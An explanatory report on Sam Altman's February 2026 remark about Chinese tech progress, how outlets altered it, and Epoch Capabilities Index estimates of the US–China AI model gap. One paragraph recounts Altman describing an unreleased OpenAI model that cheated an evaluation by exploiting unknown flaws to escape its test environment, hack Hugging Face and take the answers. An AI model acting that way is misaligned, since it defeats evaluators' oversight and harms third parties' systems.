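# Sam Altman's February 2026 remark that Chinese technology companies' progress is "remarkable"

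## What did Sam Altman say about Chinese technology companies?

In February 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the American artificial intelligence company OpenAI, told the business news channel CNBC that Chinese technology companies were making "remarkable" progress. He said they were close to the most advanced work in some areas and behind in others. He made the remark while in New Delhi for the India AI Impact Summit. By 20 February, outlets in several countries had reported it, with some differences in wording.

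Altman ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory, according to his speaker biography on Webex's *Frontier Models & AI*. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, competes directly with Chinese developers, so Altman was assessing his rivals. None of the press accounts reports him giving figures to support his opinion.

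The summit ran in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February. According to Fortune (2026), it was the fourth in a series, after Bletchley Park in Britain, Seoul and Paris, and the first in the Global South. The series started as a forum on AI safety, but governments were using the New Delhi summit to strike deals with AI companies, most of them American, according to Axios' *India AI summit sees bevy of U.S. deals* (2026). OpenAI announced partnerships with the Indian conglomerate Tata Group and with Indian universities. India presented itself as a counterweight to both the United States and China. More than 100 countries sent representatives, but the Chinese companies Altman was assessing mostly stayed away. One participant reported that "Chinese participation was almost none", according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*.

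Altman made the "remarkable" comment in the CNBC interview, which he gave on the sidelines of the summit no later than 19 February. It is easy to confuse with his other public statements that week. On 19 February he told the summit that the world "urgently" needs to regulate AI and suggested a coordinating body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026) reported. He also answered questions for an hour at an event run by The Indian Express, where China's advantages came up. Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026) dates that event to 20 February.

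### The words and the question

eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’* (2026) gives one of the fuller accounts of the interview. It attributes four short phrases about technology and China to Altman in quotation marks. The progress of Chinese companies across the tech stack is "remarkable". Advances in "many fields", AI among them, are "amazingly fast". In some areas Chinese companies are "near the frontier". The other half of that last thought, that they still trail American rivals elsewhere, is paraphrase.

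The technology stack is the set of layers an AI product depends on: electricity, chips, data centres, models and applications. That Thursday, Altman also praised India's willingness to invest across the AI stack, from infrastructure and models to applications, according to Millennium Post's *What’s happening in India with AI is really amazing*. The frontier is the highest capability that any AI model, or any company in a given field, has reached by a given date. It keeps advancing, so a company has to improve just to stay the same distance behind it.

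There is good evidence that Altman used the word "remarkable". eWeek and the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) both quote it, as does CNBC's headline, which Xony's *Sam Altman on China* lists among its sources. eWeek and CGTN also both quote "amazingly fast". The evidence for "near the frontier" is weaker, because CGTN uses almost the same words without quotation marks, and the phrase may have begun as a CNBC journalist's summary of a longer answer. The exact wording matters little, since the sense is the same in nearly every account, but "remarkable" is the safest word to quote as Altman's own.

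CNBC added context around Altman's quotations, and some of it was later attributed to him. It described the race between the United States and China towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. It also described China's efforts to build up domestic chipmakers that might one day rival Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, and investors' appetite for shares in Chinese AI firms. eWeek presents the chipmakers and the shares as background, without attributing either point to anyone. In *China is Becoming a Tech Front-runner* (2026), the Thai news outlet Thairath Online reports that Altman himself brought up the chipmakers as one of China's key strategies. This is probably a misreading of an article in which the background came straight after his remark, so it would be unsafe to cite Altman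 as having said in this interview that China could produce a competitor to Nvidia.

Thairath Online carries a longer version of the answer. In it, Altman first says he is not sure that China is underestimated, then calls the progress remarkable. He adds that people often say China is winning and ask what to do about it, which suggests to him that most of them know something significant is happening. This version was translated from English into Thai and back, so none of its phrases should be treated as his exact words. Translation is less likely to have changed the order of his points, and that order implies that the interviewer had asked whether the world underestimates China. If so, Altman called the progress remarkable while declining to endorse the interviewer's premise, which is milder than raising an alarm unprompted.

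Much of the rest of the interview was about OpenAI's finances. Altman said the company was growing "at an extremely fast rate" and should keep putting growth before profit as long as it had "reasonable unit economics", meaning that what each customer pays is reasonable relative to the cost of serving them. Much of that cost is inference, which is running a trained model to answer requests. Investors had by then put about $70 billion into OpenAI, according to the data firm Dealroom, and CNBC's sources said the company was trying to close a further round of $100 billion.

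Altman also talked about advertising in ChatGPT. He liked Instagram's kind of ad, which introduces people to products they hadn't known about, and said OpenAI still had work to do on the format. He is interested in ads because few ChatGPT users pay and OpenAI plans to spend heavily. In October 2025 he had put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, and a reported 35 million of them, about one in 23, paid for a Plus or Pro subscription, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. The same article cites OpenAI's projection of $115 billion in capital spending by 2029.

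Altman was in the middle of raising $100 billion, which gave him a reason to describe Chinese competitors as strong, because strong competition is an argument for spending heavily. He had an equally plain reason not to describe them as ahead. Calling their progress "remarkable", with some areas near the frontier and some behind, fits both. He may still have been sincere, but the remark alone is weak evidence of how advanced the companies are.

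### How the remark changed as it travelled

Two more versions appeared within about a day. The financial news service Benzinga made a short video, and a brief item on an investors' site, Deep News' *Sam Altman Acknowledges Remarkable Progress by Chinese Tech Firms*, is dated 19 February. The five accounts differ in substance as well as style.

| Outlet | What the progress covers | What is moving fast | Where Chinese companies stand |
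|---|---|---|---|
| eWeek | The tech stack | "Many fields", including AI | Near the frontier in some areas, behind US rivals in others |
| CGTN | The AI stack | Many technology fields, particularly AI | Near the global frontier in some areas; nothing on where they trail |
| Benzinga | The AI stack | Many fields | Some firms near the frontier, others not |
| Deep News | The entire technology stack | AI and "many other areas" | Near the cutting edge in some fields, slightly behind in others |
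| Thairath Online | The entire stack and many industries | China's own advances | Nearly at the forefront in some areas, behind the US in others |

CGTN made the most obvious change by reporting Altman's praise without the part about Chinese companies trailing. Its sentence starts with "while" but ends without the expected contrast. An editor may have cut the missing half on purpose or by accident.

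Benzinga's change is subtler. In most versions, Altman says Chinese companies do well at some things and less well at others. In Benzinga's, he says some companies are near the frontier and the rest are not. The first claim could be true of a country whose best laboratory writes excellent software but runs it on inferior chips, and the second of a country with two or three outstanding companies and many weaker ones. Benzinga's video caption also said Altman had "warned" about accelerating Chinese progress, but he gives no warning in the transcript. The closest thing to one is a comment on Chinese subsidies by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith.

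The reports also differ on what is moving fast. eWeek, CGTN and Benzinga have Altman describing technology in many fields, which a reader could take to mean technology everywhere, including in American laboratories. Thairath Online applies the speed to China specifically, as does a headline listed by Xony, in which Altman says that China is advancing "astonishingly fast". The word "astonishingly" seems to be another product of translation. Deep News also prints it inside quotation marks, and has Altman calling the progress "extraordinary", although its own headline says "remarkable". Whoever prepared the text had apparently translated his English into another language and back, and kept the quotation marks.

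Other retellings departed further from the interview. In *Sam Altman admits Chinese AI progress is actually incredible*, Campbell places the interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos and says Altman predicted two separate and equally powerful AI ecosystems. No report closer to the interview includes this prediction. Campbell's examples of Chinese strength, including Alibaba's Qwen-72B model, were more than two years old, which is another reason to set the article aside.

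Xony's page makes a different mistake by merging two interviews. It summarises the New Delhi remark as a warning to the United States not to underestimate China. Altman gave a similar warning in August 2025, and Xony's source list includes a headline about it alongside the February ones. The confusion is understandable, because the August warning was circulating again that week. On 17 February, before the CNBC interview became news, a commentary on CGTN (2026) quoted it and argued that a run of new Chinese models was proving Altman's anxiety right. But if Thairath Online reports the gist of the February answer correctly, Xony's summary is close to the opposite of what Altman said, which was that he was unsure China is underestimated at all.

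### What the claim leaves open

Even the best-supported version of the remark is vague. Altman doesn't name a company, specify which areas he means, or say how far "behind" is in any of the accounts.

If Altman had AI models in mind, the obvious candidates were those launched in February 2026 by three Chinese start-ups, MiniMax, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI. Johnston and Incera (2026), in *Generative AI Digest*, a monthly review from the research firm S&P Global, judged that these models were quickly closing the gap with Western rivals on specialised benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models. The progress was particularly clear in coding and in tasks where a model plans and acts over several steps. This judgement covers only specialised benchmarks, and a model can do very well on one set of tasks and less well on another.

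Zhipu's model GLM-5 shows how broad the phrase "near the frontier" is. The company, which also trades as Z.ai, released it on 11 February, about a week before Altman spoke. GLM-5 is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that others can run and modify it. According to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first among open-weight models. On LMArena's Text Arena, where people vote for the better of competing models' answers, it was first among open models and eleventh overall. It solved 77.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, and scored 92.7% on the 2026 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

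Whether eleventh overall counts as near the frontier is debatable. A single American company can hold several of the top ten places with variants of one model, so the rank overstates how many competitors were ahead. But the models at the top were closed, meaning their developers don't release the parameters, and the rank doesn't show how long Zhipu would need to catch up with them.

The same model, GLM-5, shows why the answer can differ between layers of the stack. It has 744 billion parameters, of which it uses 40 billion for each token (a word or word fragment), and Zhipu trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens. A standard rule of thumb estimates training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, at six operations per active parameter per token. For GLM-5 that comes to 6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion, or about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inference takes roughly two operations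 per active parameter, or 80 billion per token for GLM-5, but the developer must run them for every token of every answer to every user. A company can therefore have a model that scores close to the best and still lack the chips to serve it to hundreds of millions of people or to train a much larger successor. Altman's sentence would be true of such a company, and also of one with plenty of hardware and a mediocre model.

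Altman's remark also mixes speed with position, using "remarkable" for the companies' progress and "near the frontier" for where that progress has brought them. Suppose a Chinese laboratory reaches in February 2026 the level an American one had reached the previous August, putting it six months behind. If both then improve at the same rapid pace, the Chinese laboratory will still be six months behind a year later, even though its progress over that year will have been remarkable by any ordinary standard. The gap closes only if the follower moves faster than the leader, and in the better-attested versions of the interview Altman doesn't say that this is happening.

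It is also unclear whether the frontier Altman meant includes models that OpenAI has built but not yet released. Outsiders compare released models, but Altman also knows about OpenAI's unreleased ones, so a Chinese model that looks close to the best public models may look further behind to him.

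## How does the remark compare with what Altman has said before and since?

In October 2026, Altman told the American news outlet POLITICO that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than the best model inside any Chinese company. By then he had been answering questions about Chinese AI for almost two years, and his tone had changed much more than the substance of his answers. He first urged an American lead, then sounded openly worried, then offered praise, and by the summer of 2026 sounded almost unconcerned.

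### From DeepSeek to "I'm worried about China"

In December 2024 Altman argued on Fox News that the United States had to lead in AI and needed to build the infrastructure to do so. A month later the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem step by step before answering. In a post on X, Altman called R1 "impressive", especially for what it could do at its price, and promised that OpenAI would deliver much better models. In February 2025 he called DeepSeek's effort "nice work".

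On 8 May 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that American models were the best in the world, but that their lead was hard to measure and did not amount to a great deal of time. He was no more precise about the length of the lead when POLITICO asked him in 2026.

Three months after the hearing, Altman was blunter, telling CNBC "I'm worried about China" in an interview published on 18 August 2025. Windows Central's *I'm worried about China* reports that he warned that the United States was underestimating Chinese progress. He also doubted that asking which country was ahead could settle the matter, because there were "a lot of layers to the whole thing", including research, products and inference capacity. On inference capacity, he thought China "probably can build faster".

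This answer adds some detail missing from the New Delhi interview. Inference capacity depends more on chips, data centres and electricity than on the quality of the models. However, Altman was talking about the speed of construction and did not say that China already had more capacity. The two interviews were also six months apart. The August answer is a reasonable guide to the kind of progress he had in mind in February, but he may have been thinking of other areas too.

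OpenAI had already acted on the worry. In early August 2025, days before it launched GPT-5, the company released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first since 2019. Altman told CNBC that without them the world was heading towards being "mostly built on Chinese open source models". He said this had "loomed large" in the decision, although OpenAI had other reasons too. The release is better evidence of concern than the interview, because publishing a model's parameters means giving away something the company could have sold. It also suggests that the concern was about Chinese models being free, since developers can come to depend on free models even if better ones are for sale elsewhere.

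### Calmer answers in the summer of 2026

After New Delhi, Altman next discussed China in a CNBC interview on 1 June 2026, at the building site of a one-gigawatt data centre in Saline, Michigan. The data centre was part of OpenAI's Stargate project, and OpenAI was to be its main customer. The interviewer, David Faber, put the cost at $16 billion for the site and buildings and at least $30 billion more for the equipment inside. He suggested that the race with China was one reason to build as many data centres as possible, as quickly as possible.

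Altman only partly agreed, saying that thinking of it as a race was okay in some ways and "really dangerous" in others (CNBC, 2026). He saw nothing wrong with the United States trying to win and take most of the economic benefit. But he did not want countries to race in areas where a mistake could hurt everyone, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and loss of control over AI systems. Faber objected that this did not describe the current situation. Altman conceded that AI was still mostly an economic matter, but he thought companies and governments had begun to treat the largest risks separately. He had read that the subject came up during President Trump's recent visit to China.

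On 9 July OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models generally available, and Julia Boorstin of CNBC asked Altman about reports that Chinese models were catching up. He replied that Chinese open-source models were "getting very good" and added, "I think that's fine." He said he expected OpenAI to keep having the best models in the world, and that those were what people really wanted (CNBC, 2026). Eleven months earlier, he had released two open models, partly because Chinese ones were spreading.

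Altman had to defend that calm within weeks, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and the investor Patrick O'Shaughnessy asked him about it on the podcast Invest Like the Best. They discussed it for under three minutes, according to the timestamps in the episode listing. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published a shortened translation, *Sam Altman谈Kimi、蒸馏和机器人* (2026), which is more reliable for his argument than for his exact words.

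In that translation, Altman says OpenAI wants to offer the best choice at every point on the Pareto frontier of intelligence and price. A model is on this frontier if no other model is cheaper and at least as capable, or more capable at the same price or less. He claims that OpenAI was already better value than Kimi for customers who needed a particular response speed. This claim doesn't cover other speeds.

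O'Shaughnessy then asked how OpenAI would pay for its next round of training if a rival trained a model on the outputs of OpenAI's, a technique known as distillation, and served it for a hundredth of the cost. Altman said the volume of use would pay for it. Most of OpenAI's future computing power would go to serving paying customers, and with revenue in the trillions of dollars, even a modest margin would cover some enormous training runs. Better models would also bring in more use, which would help pay for further improvements.

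By this argument, OpenAI can keep going as long as its yearly revenue, minus the cost of serving customers, covers the cost of training. A hypothetical 10% margin on $2 trillion in revenue, for example, would leave $200 billion for training. But cheap competitors can reduce both margin and revenue by forcing prices down and taking customers away. Altman's answer works if OpenAI keeps most of its customers, which a good, cheap Chinese model puts in doubt.

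He expected to keep them because, as he told O'Shaughnessy, nearly all the returns go to models at the frontier, so a company slightly behind would earn little. Yet Huxiu also summarises him as saying that intelligence will gradually become a commodity, and that OpenAI's advantages will lie in its computing power and its users' habits. These ideas are in tension. Kimi K3 would have to be the best model to matter if customers will always pay extra for the best, but only good enough if they come to see models as interchangeable. Altman may have meant that the first is true now and the second will be true later, in which case his reason for calm is temporary.

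### The October claim about unreleased models

POLITICO published the interview at the start of October to launch Decoded, its technology newsletter and podcast. *Sam Altman专访* (虎嗅网, 2026), another condensed translation on Huxiu, includes the exchange on China. The interviewer, Brendan Bordelon, asked how far ahead of comparable Chinese companies OpenAI was. Altman said there was still a clear generational gap, which he found hard to express in months, but he was sure that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than any Chinese company's best internal model.

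This is his strongest claim about China, and outsiders can't easily check it. Altman can see test results for OpenAI's unreleased models but has no comparable view of what Moonshot or Alibaba is developing, so he must infer their side of the comparison, presumably from their published models. The claim may well be right, but outsiders can learn little from his confidence about how he reached it.

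An unreleased model is also of limited use to anyone choosing between products. In the same interview, Altman discussed GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had held back because it did not pass the company's alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model stays within its instructions. OpenAI could therefore be far ahead in its laboratory but have a much smaller lead in the products it sells.

His view of American leadership had also become more qualified. According to Huxiu, he still wanted the United States to have the strongest models and the most computing power, but he rejected the idea that only Americans should benefit. In a Russian translation of the interview, ИноСМИ's *Потеря контроля* (2026), he says disaster could come from losing control of AI or from an excessive concentration of power. He thought it would be worse for a single country to hold that power than for a handful of companies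 or people to hold it. He didn't explain how large an American lead could grow before it became such a danger.

### What changed, and what did not

From the beginning, Altman has paired praise with a claim to be ahead. In January 2025 he called DeepSeek's R1 impressive and promised that OpenAI would deliver better models. In July 2026 he called Chinese models very good and promised that OpenAI would continue to have the best ones. The February remark follows the same pattern but was broader than his earlier praise. He had previously praised one model from one company, and in New Delhi he praised Chinese companies across the technology stack. The idea that they could be close in one layer and behind in another goes back to at least August 2025. Even the October claim is consistent with that idea, since it ranks only models, not chips or power stations.

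Altman's worry did fade, and in the podcast he explained this by saying he might be too confident about OpenAI's progress and the models it had on the way. Weaker competition can't be the reason, because by his own account the Chinese models were improving. A change of audience doesn't explain it either, because he gave the August 2025, February, June and July interviews to the same business channel.

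Altman had also become more worried about something else, which may well have made a cheaper competitor seem like an ordinary business problem. He said on the podcast that he would rather other companies did not distil OpenAI's models, but that this was not among his ten biggest worries. When O'Shaughnessy asked what was, he described a security incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model cheated in an evaluation. The model combined several previously unknown software flaws to escape its test environment and reach the internet, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took the answers. OpenAI paused training as a result.

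The contrast between "worried" and "fine" is also less sharp than it looks, because in August 2025 Altman was talking about China's whole effort, including how fast it could build, and in July 2026 he was talking about open-source models. He did not withdraw the earlier point about construction in any later interview, so he could have held both opinions at once.

### Whether the remarks serve OpenAI

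Altman's remarks about China may serve OpenAI's interests. Bordelon put the company's infrastructure commitments at about $750 billion by 2030, and Altman told him that silicon wafers, chip packaging and electricity were driving up costs, though money was still coming in. Governments can't do much about wafers in the short run, but they can speed up permits and power connections, and they are more likely to do so if they believe China builds faster.

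Talk of a close race brings a similar gain on regulation, since politicians who believe it will hesitate to slow down their country's companies. Altman told a congressional hearing in May 2023 that an agency should license the most powerful models. In July 2026, after government testing had delayed GPT-5.6 by a couple of weeks, he told CNBC he hoped regulation would be "light", although he also called the testing productive. In October he supported requirements for frontier models but opposed licences for those a generation or two behind.

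In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a $100 million network of political committees backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others. The network was set up to support politicians friendly to AI and oppose those it regards as holding the industry back. That October it created an offshoot, Build American AI, which planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). CNBC calculated in *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) that by the end of June 2026 the two largest AI political committees had raised more than $200 million and put at least $44 million into 40 congressional candidates.

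Build American AI also paid for messages about China, as Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired in May 2026. According to her article, which the newsletter Obsolete quotes, marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a single TikTok video presenting China's technological rise as a threat. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign, told Lorenz that the aim was to shift public debate subtly by presenting Chinese AI progress as a serious risk to Americans' safety and well-being. SM4 approached creators on both the left and the right, according to a summary of the article on *The Bad Place*, which adds that OpenAI and the data company Palantir denied supporting the campaign directly.

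The denial is compatible with the rest of the record, because the money that connects OpenAI to the network came from Brockman. In the October interview, Bordelon put it to Altman that Brockman had given $25 million, later apologised to OpenAI's staff for the distraction, and stopped further donations. Altman replied that he no longer gave money to any political candidate. ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026) reports that he also told POLITICO the industry's political spending was clearly not working and that many of its members showed no understanding of the public's concerns. The campaign was already public by then, so keeping his distance was also prudent.

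Altman's own statements in 2026 don't match the campaign's message. The clearest example is the Michigan interview, held in a data centre, where Faber put to him the China argument for building such centres and Altman called part of it dangerous. He justified the expense by pointing to customer demand. In July he asked for light regulation without citing China as a reason. He had two good opportunities within six weeks to frighten Washington into helping him and used neither, which suggests that this wasn't his main aim.

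The sceptic can answer that sounding calm about rivals is also good for business, because on the day of a product launch a company wants customers to hear that its rivals are no threat. In October, Altman also had a new reason to describe OpenAI's lead as large. Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* that three weeks earlier Altman had backed a call by Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, for the industry to improve its models more slowly. Slowing down is easier to defend if the nearest foreign competitor is far behind.

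All of this is true, but it weakens the objection. If alarm helps OpenAI with governments and calm helps it with customers, self-interest can explain anything Altman might say about China, so it can't show which of his statements are wrong. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI* observed of two other claims he made that neither was false and that OpenAI needed people to believe both. The same could easily be true of his remarks on China. Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, complains more broadly that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions instead of how to regulate their companies. That is a good reason to spend less time on Altman's feelings about Chinese AI, but it doesn't affect whether he is right.

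Altman's interests help show which half of each statement to trust more, the praise for competitors or the claim that OpenAI leads. Praising competitors is a risk for a company that is raising money, as OpenAI was in February, because investors who hear that Chinese companies are near the frontier may wonder how long OpenAI can charge more than they do. The risk is modest, since he always adds that OpenAI is ahead, and a strong rival can also help justify heavy spending. Still, he had less to gain from calling Chinese progress remarkable than from saying that his own company leads, so the praise deserves somewhat more weight. Outsiders can measure OpenAI's lead for themselves, at least for released models.

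## How many months behind the frontier are Chinese AI models?

When Altman gave his interview in February 2026, the best Chinese models were about six or seven months behind the best American ones. By early December the gap had probably fallen to between three and five months, but it was growing again. These figures cover only released models, and they depend on how an analyst converts test scores into months. Defensible methods can give estimates several months apart for the same Chinese model on the same day.

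### From points to months

A follower can be behind in two senses. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that people who talk about the gap usually mean the backward-looking one. Anyone can work that out from past releases, whereas the forward-looking gap is a forecast.

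Suppose the leader is g points ahead on some scale of capability and steadily gains r points a year, while the follower steadily gains s. The backward-looking gap, the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, is g/r years. The forward-looking gap, the time the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, is g/s years. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same rate. If the leader is 8 points ahead and gains 14 a year while the follower gains 10, the gap is 6.9 months looking back and 9.6 months looking forward.

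Under the formula, the same lead equals fewer months when the leader is improving faster. If American laboratories doubled their pace, an 8-point lead would shrink from 6.9 months to 3.4, even though the Chinese laboratories would still be 8 points behind.

Real progress is uneven, because laboratories release models every few weeks or months and a new model rarely matches an old one's score exactly. Suppose American laboratories release a model scoring 100 on 1 January and another scoring 110 on 1 June, and a Chinese laboratory reaches 103 on 1 September. The gap is eight months if an analyst counts from the January model, which the Chinese one has overtaken, and three months if the analyst counts from the June model, which is still ahead.

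Both conventions are in use. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *Podcast #21*, count from the release of the model that a newcomer has finally surpassed, which gives the longer figure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts from the first day a leading model matched or beat the newcomer's score, which gives the shorter one.

The alternative is to draw a trend line through each country's record-setting models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. scaling01 prefers this method because it treats both sides alike and shows whether the gap is growing. However, the result depends on the type of curve, and a line fitted to several years of data shifts only slowly after a real change of pace. Matching models by date shows such a change at once, but a lucky release date can look like progress.

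### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Either method needs one scale that covers several years of models, and no single benchmark stays useful that long. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark is a product of its era, so judging all past models on one fixed set is a mistake. A test that separated models well in 2023 may be too easy for all current models, while 2023 models would have scored near zero on a test that is hard today.

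The research institute Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get round this problem by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI compares the approach to chess ratings, which can place players and puzzles on the same scale. The statistical method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare pupils who sat different papers.

The index gives each model one number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope α. The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), starts from the simple idea that a model's accuracy rises roughly in line with its capability. That can't hold at the extremes, because scores stop at 0% and 100%, so the expected score follows a logistic curve, which flattens at both ends:

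expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 145.28 should score 28%, and a model at 153.99 should score 69%. On an easier benchmark, with a difficulty of 120 and the same slope, both should score above 99%, so that benchmark is almost useless for telling which model is better.

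Nobody can observe capability, difficulty or slope directly, so Epoch looks for the values that together best reproduce a large, incomplete table of scores. It has to estimate them all at once, because a score of 60% is impressive only if the benchmark is hard, and Epoch judges a benchmark to be hard when capable models do badly on it. It can compare two models that never took the same test if other models' scores link the tests they did take. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current version uses Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each number as well as a best estimate.

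The scores alone don't determine the scale. For example, adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch therefore sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

The index's largest assumption is that capability has one dimension. If one model is better at programming and another at mathematics, the index must still rank them, and the ranking can depend on how many benchmarks of each kind it includes. For example, when Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, scaling01 found it level with the best American model at optimising code for AI chips, but behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on the advanced mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. A single number for Kimi K3 averages a gap of roughly zero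 with one of more than half a year.

Epoch also assumes that a benchmark is equally difficult for every model of a given capability, but a developer that trains its model towards well-known public tests can raise the model's score by more than its ability. Epoch has to assume a particular curve too, which determines whether the step from 145 to 150 is as large as that from 150 to 155. The choice of curve matters for converting points into months at a fixed rate, but much less for matching, which needs only the order of the models and their release dates.

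### The gap when Altman spoke

The rate for converting points into months comes from how fast the top ECI score has risen. Epoch AI calculated that the score rose by about 14 points a year after OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason step by step.

Around the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was first in Epoch's table at 153.99, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was the best Chinese model at 145.28. At 14 points a year, the 8.71-point difference equals 0.62 years, or about seven and a half months.

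That figure is less precise than it looks. Gemini 3 Pro's confidence interval was 151.50 to 159.37, and Qwen3-Max's was 139.81 to 153.20. If both errors were as large as the intervals allow, Qwen3-Max could have been slightly ahead or almost 17 months behind, but errors that large in opposite directions are unlikely. Treating the errors as independent gives a more likely gap of 0.4 to 16.4 points, or about ten days to 14 months. Even this range is probably too wide, because the two models share many benchmarks, and misjudging a benchmark's difficulty moves both scores in the same direction.

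Matching by date gives a different answer from the same table. Epoch counts two models as equal if their scores are within one point. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, scored 146.76, which put Qwen3-Max 1.48 points behind, too far to count as equal. The last day the leading American model was no better than Qwen3-Max was therefore 15 April 2025, about ten months before the interview. If Qwen3-Max had scored half a point more, the matching gap would have been months shorter.

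Newer models and data settle part of the disagreement. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February. In a later version of the table, from May, Epoch AI scored them at 148.22 and 155.89, a difference of 7.67 points, or 6.6 months at the usual rate. Kimi K2.5 had passed o3 but was still behind GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, so matching gives a lag of at least 6.4 months on 18 February.

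The two methods now roughly agree, and the best estimate of the gap just before the interview is six to seven months. The confidence intervals are still wide, and Epoch's revisions can easily change the order of the models. Between the two versions, DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 144.60 to 146.46 and overtook Qwen3-Max, which fell to 144.94.

This leaves out models that only their developers could use. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February, within days of the interview. By converting the score from Anthropic's own version of the index, scaling01 estimates the model's ECI at about 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. That puts it nearly 13 points, or about 11 months, ahead of Kimi K2.5. The figure is rough, because the version available to staff may have differed from the one Anthropic later tested. If Altman was counting unreleased models of similar strength,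 he was describing a gap of about 11 months as "near the frontier".

### Seven months or four?

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. For each day, Epoch measured the gap as the time since the leading American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model. The longest gap came early in this period. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024.

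In May 2026 Epoch compared open-weight models with closed ones instead and found an average gap of four months since January. The two results measure different gaps, so they don't show a fall from seven months to four. An earlier Epoch comparison of open and closed models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, had found an average gap of three months, so on that measure the gap had grown slightly.

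Epoch considers the gap between open and closed models closely related to the gap between Chinese and American ones, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. But some of the strongest open models of 2023 and 2024 were American. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the best closed model at its release, by Raschka's calculation on another index. Such a model shortens the open–closed gap without affecting the gap between countries. Conversely, Qwen3-Max is Chinese but closed.

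The rule for catching up affects the recent figures more. In the comparison of countries, a Chinese model had to come within one point of an American one. In the comparison of open and closed models, Epoch reran the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores (bootstrapping) and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed one in at least 5% of the runs. This test is generous, since a model can pass even if its best estimate is several points lower. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the gap rose from four months to six.

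Over those five months, the open models were 8 points behind on average, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, 8 points is almost seven months, while four months would be 4.7 points. Most of the difference between four months and seven arises because the statistical test resolves uncertainty in the follower's favor. Epoch compared the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one model to the other.

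Six months is therefore a better estimate than four of how far behind the models probably were in early 2026. The lower figure is only the lag behind the most recent closed model that the data can't clearly show to be better. Epoch also thinks its estimate may be too low for reasons unrelated to the rule. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

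### From Kimi K3 to December

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* acknowledges that the model's overall performance still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. From the first benchmark results, scaling01 estimated an unofficial ECI of 155.53, between the scores of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. That put Kimi K3 5.3 months behind counting from GPT-5.3 Codex, or 4.4 months counting from GPT-5.4 Pro. The 90% interval for the score, 153.87 to 158.21, widens the range to roughly three to seven months.

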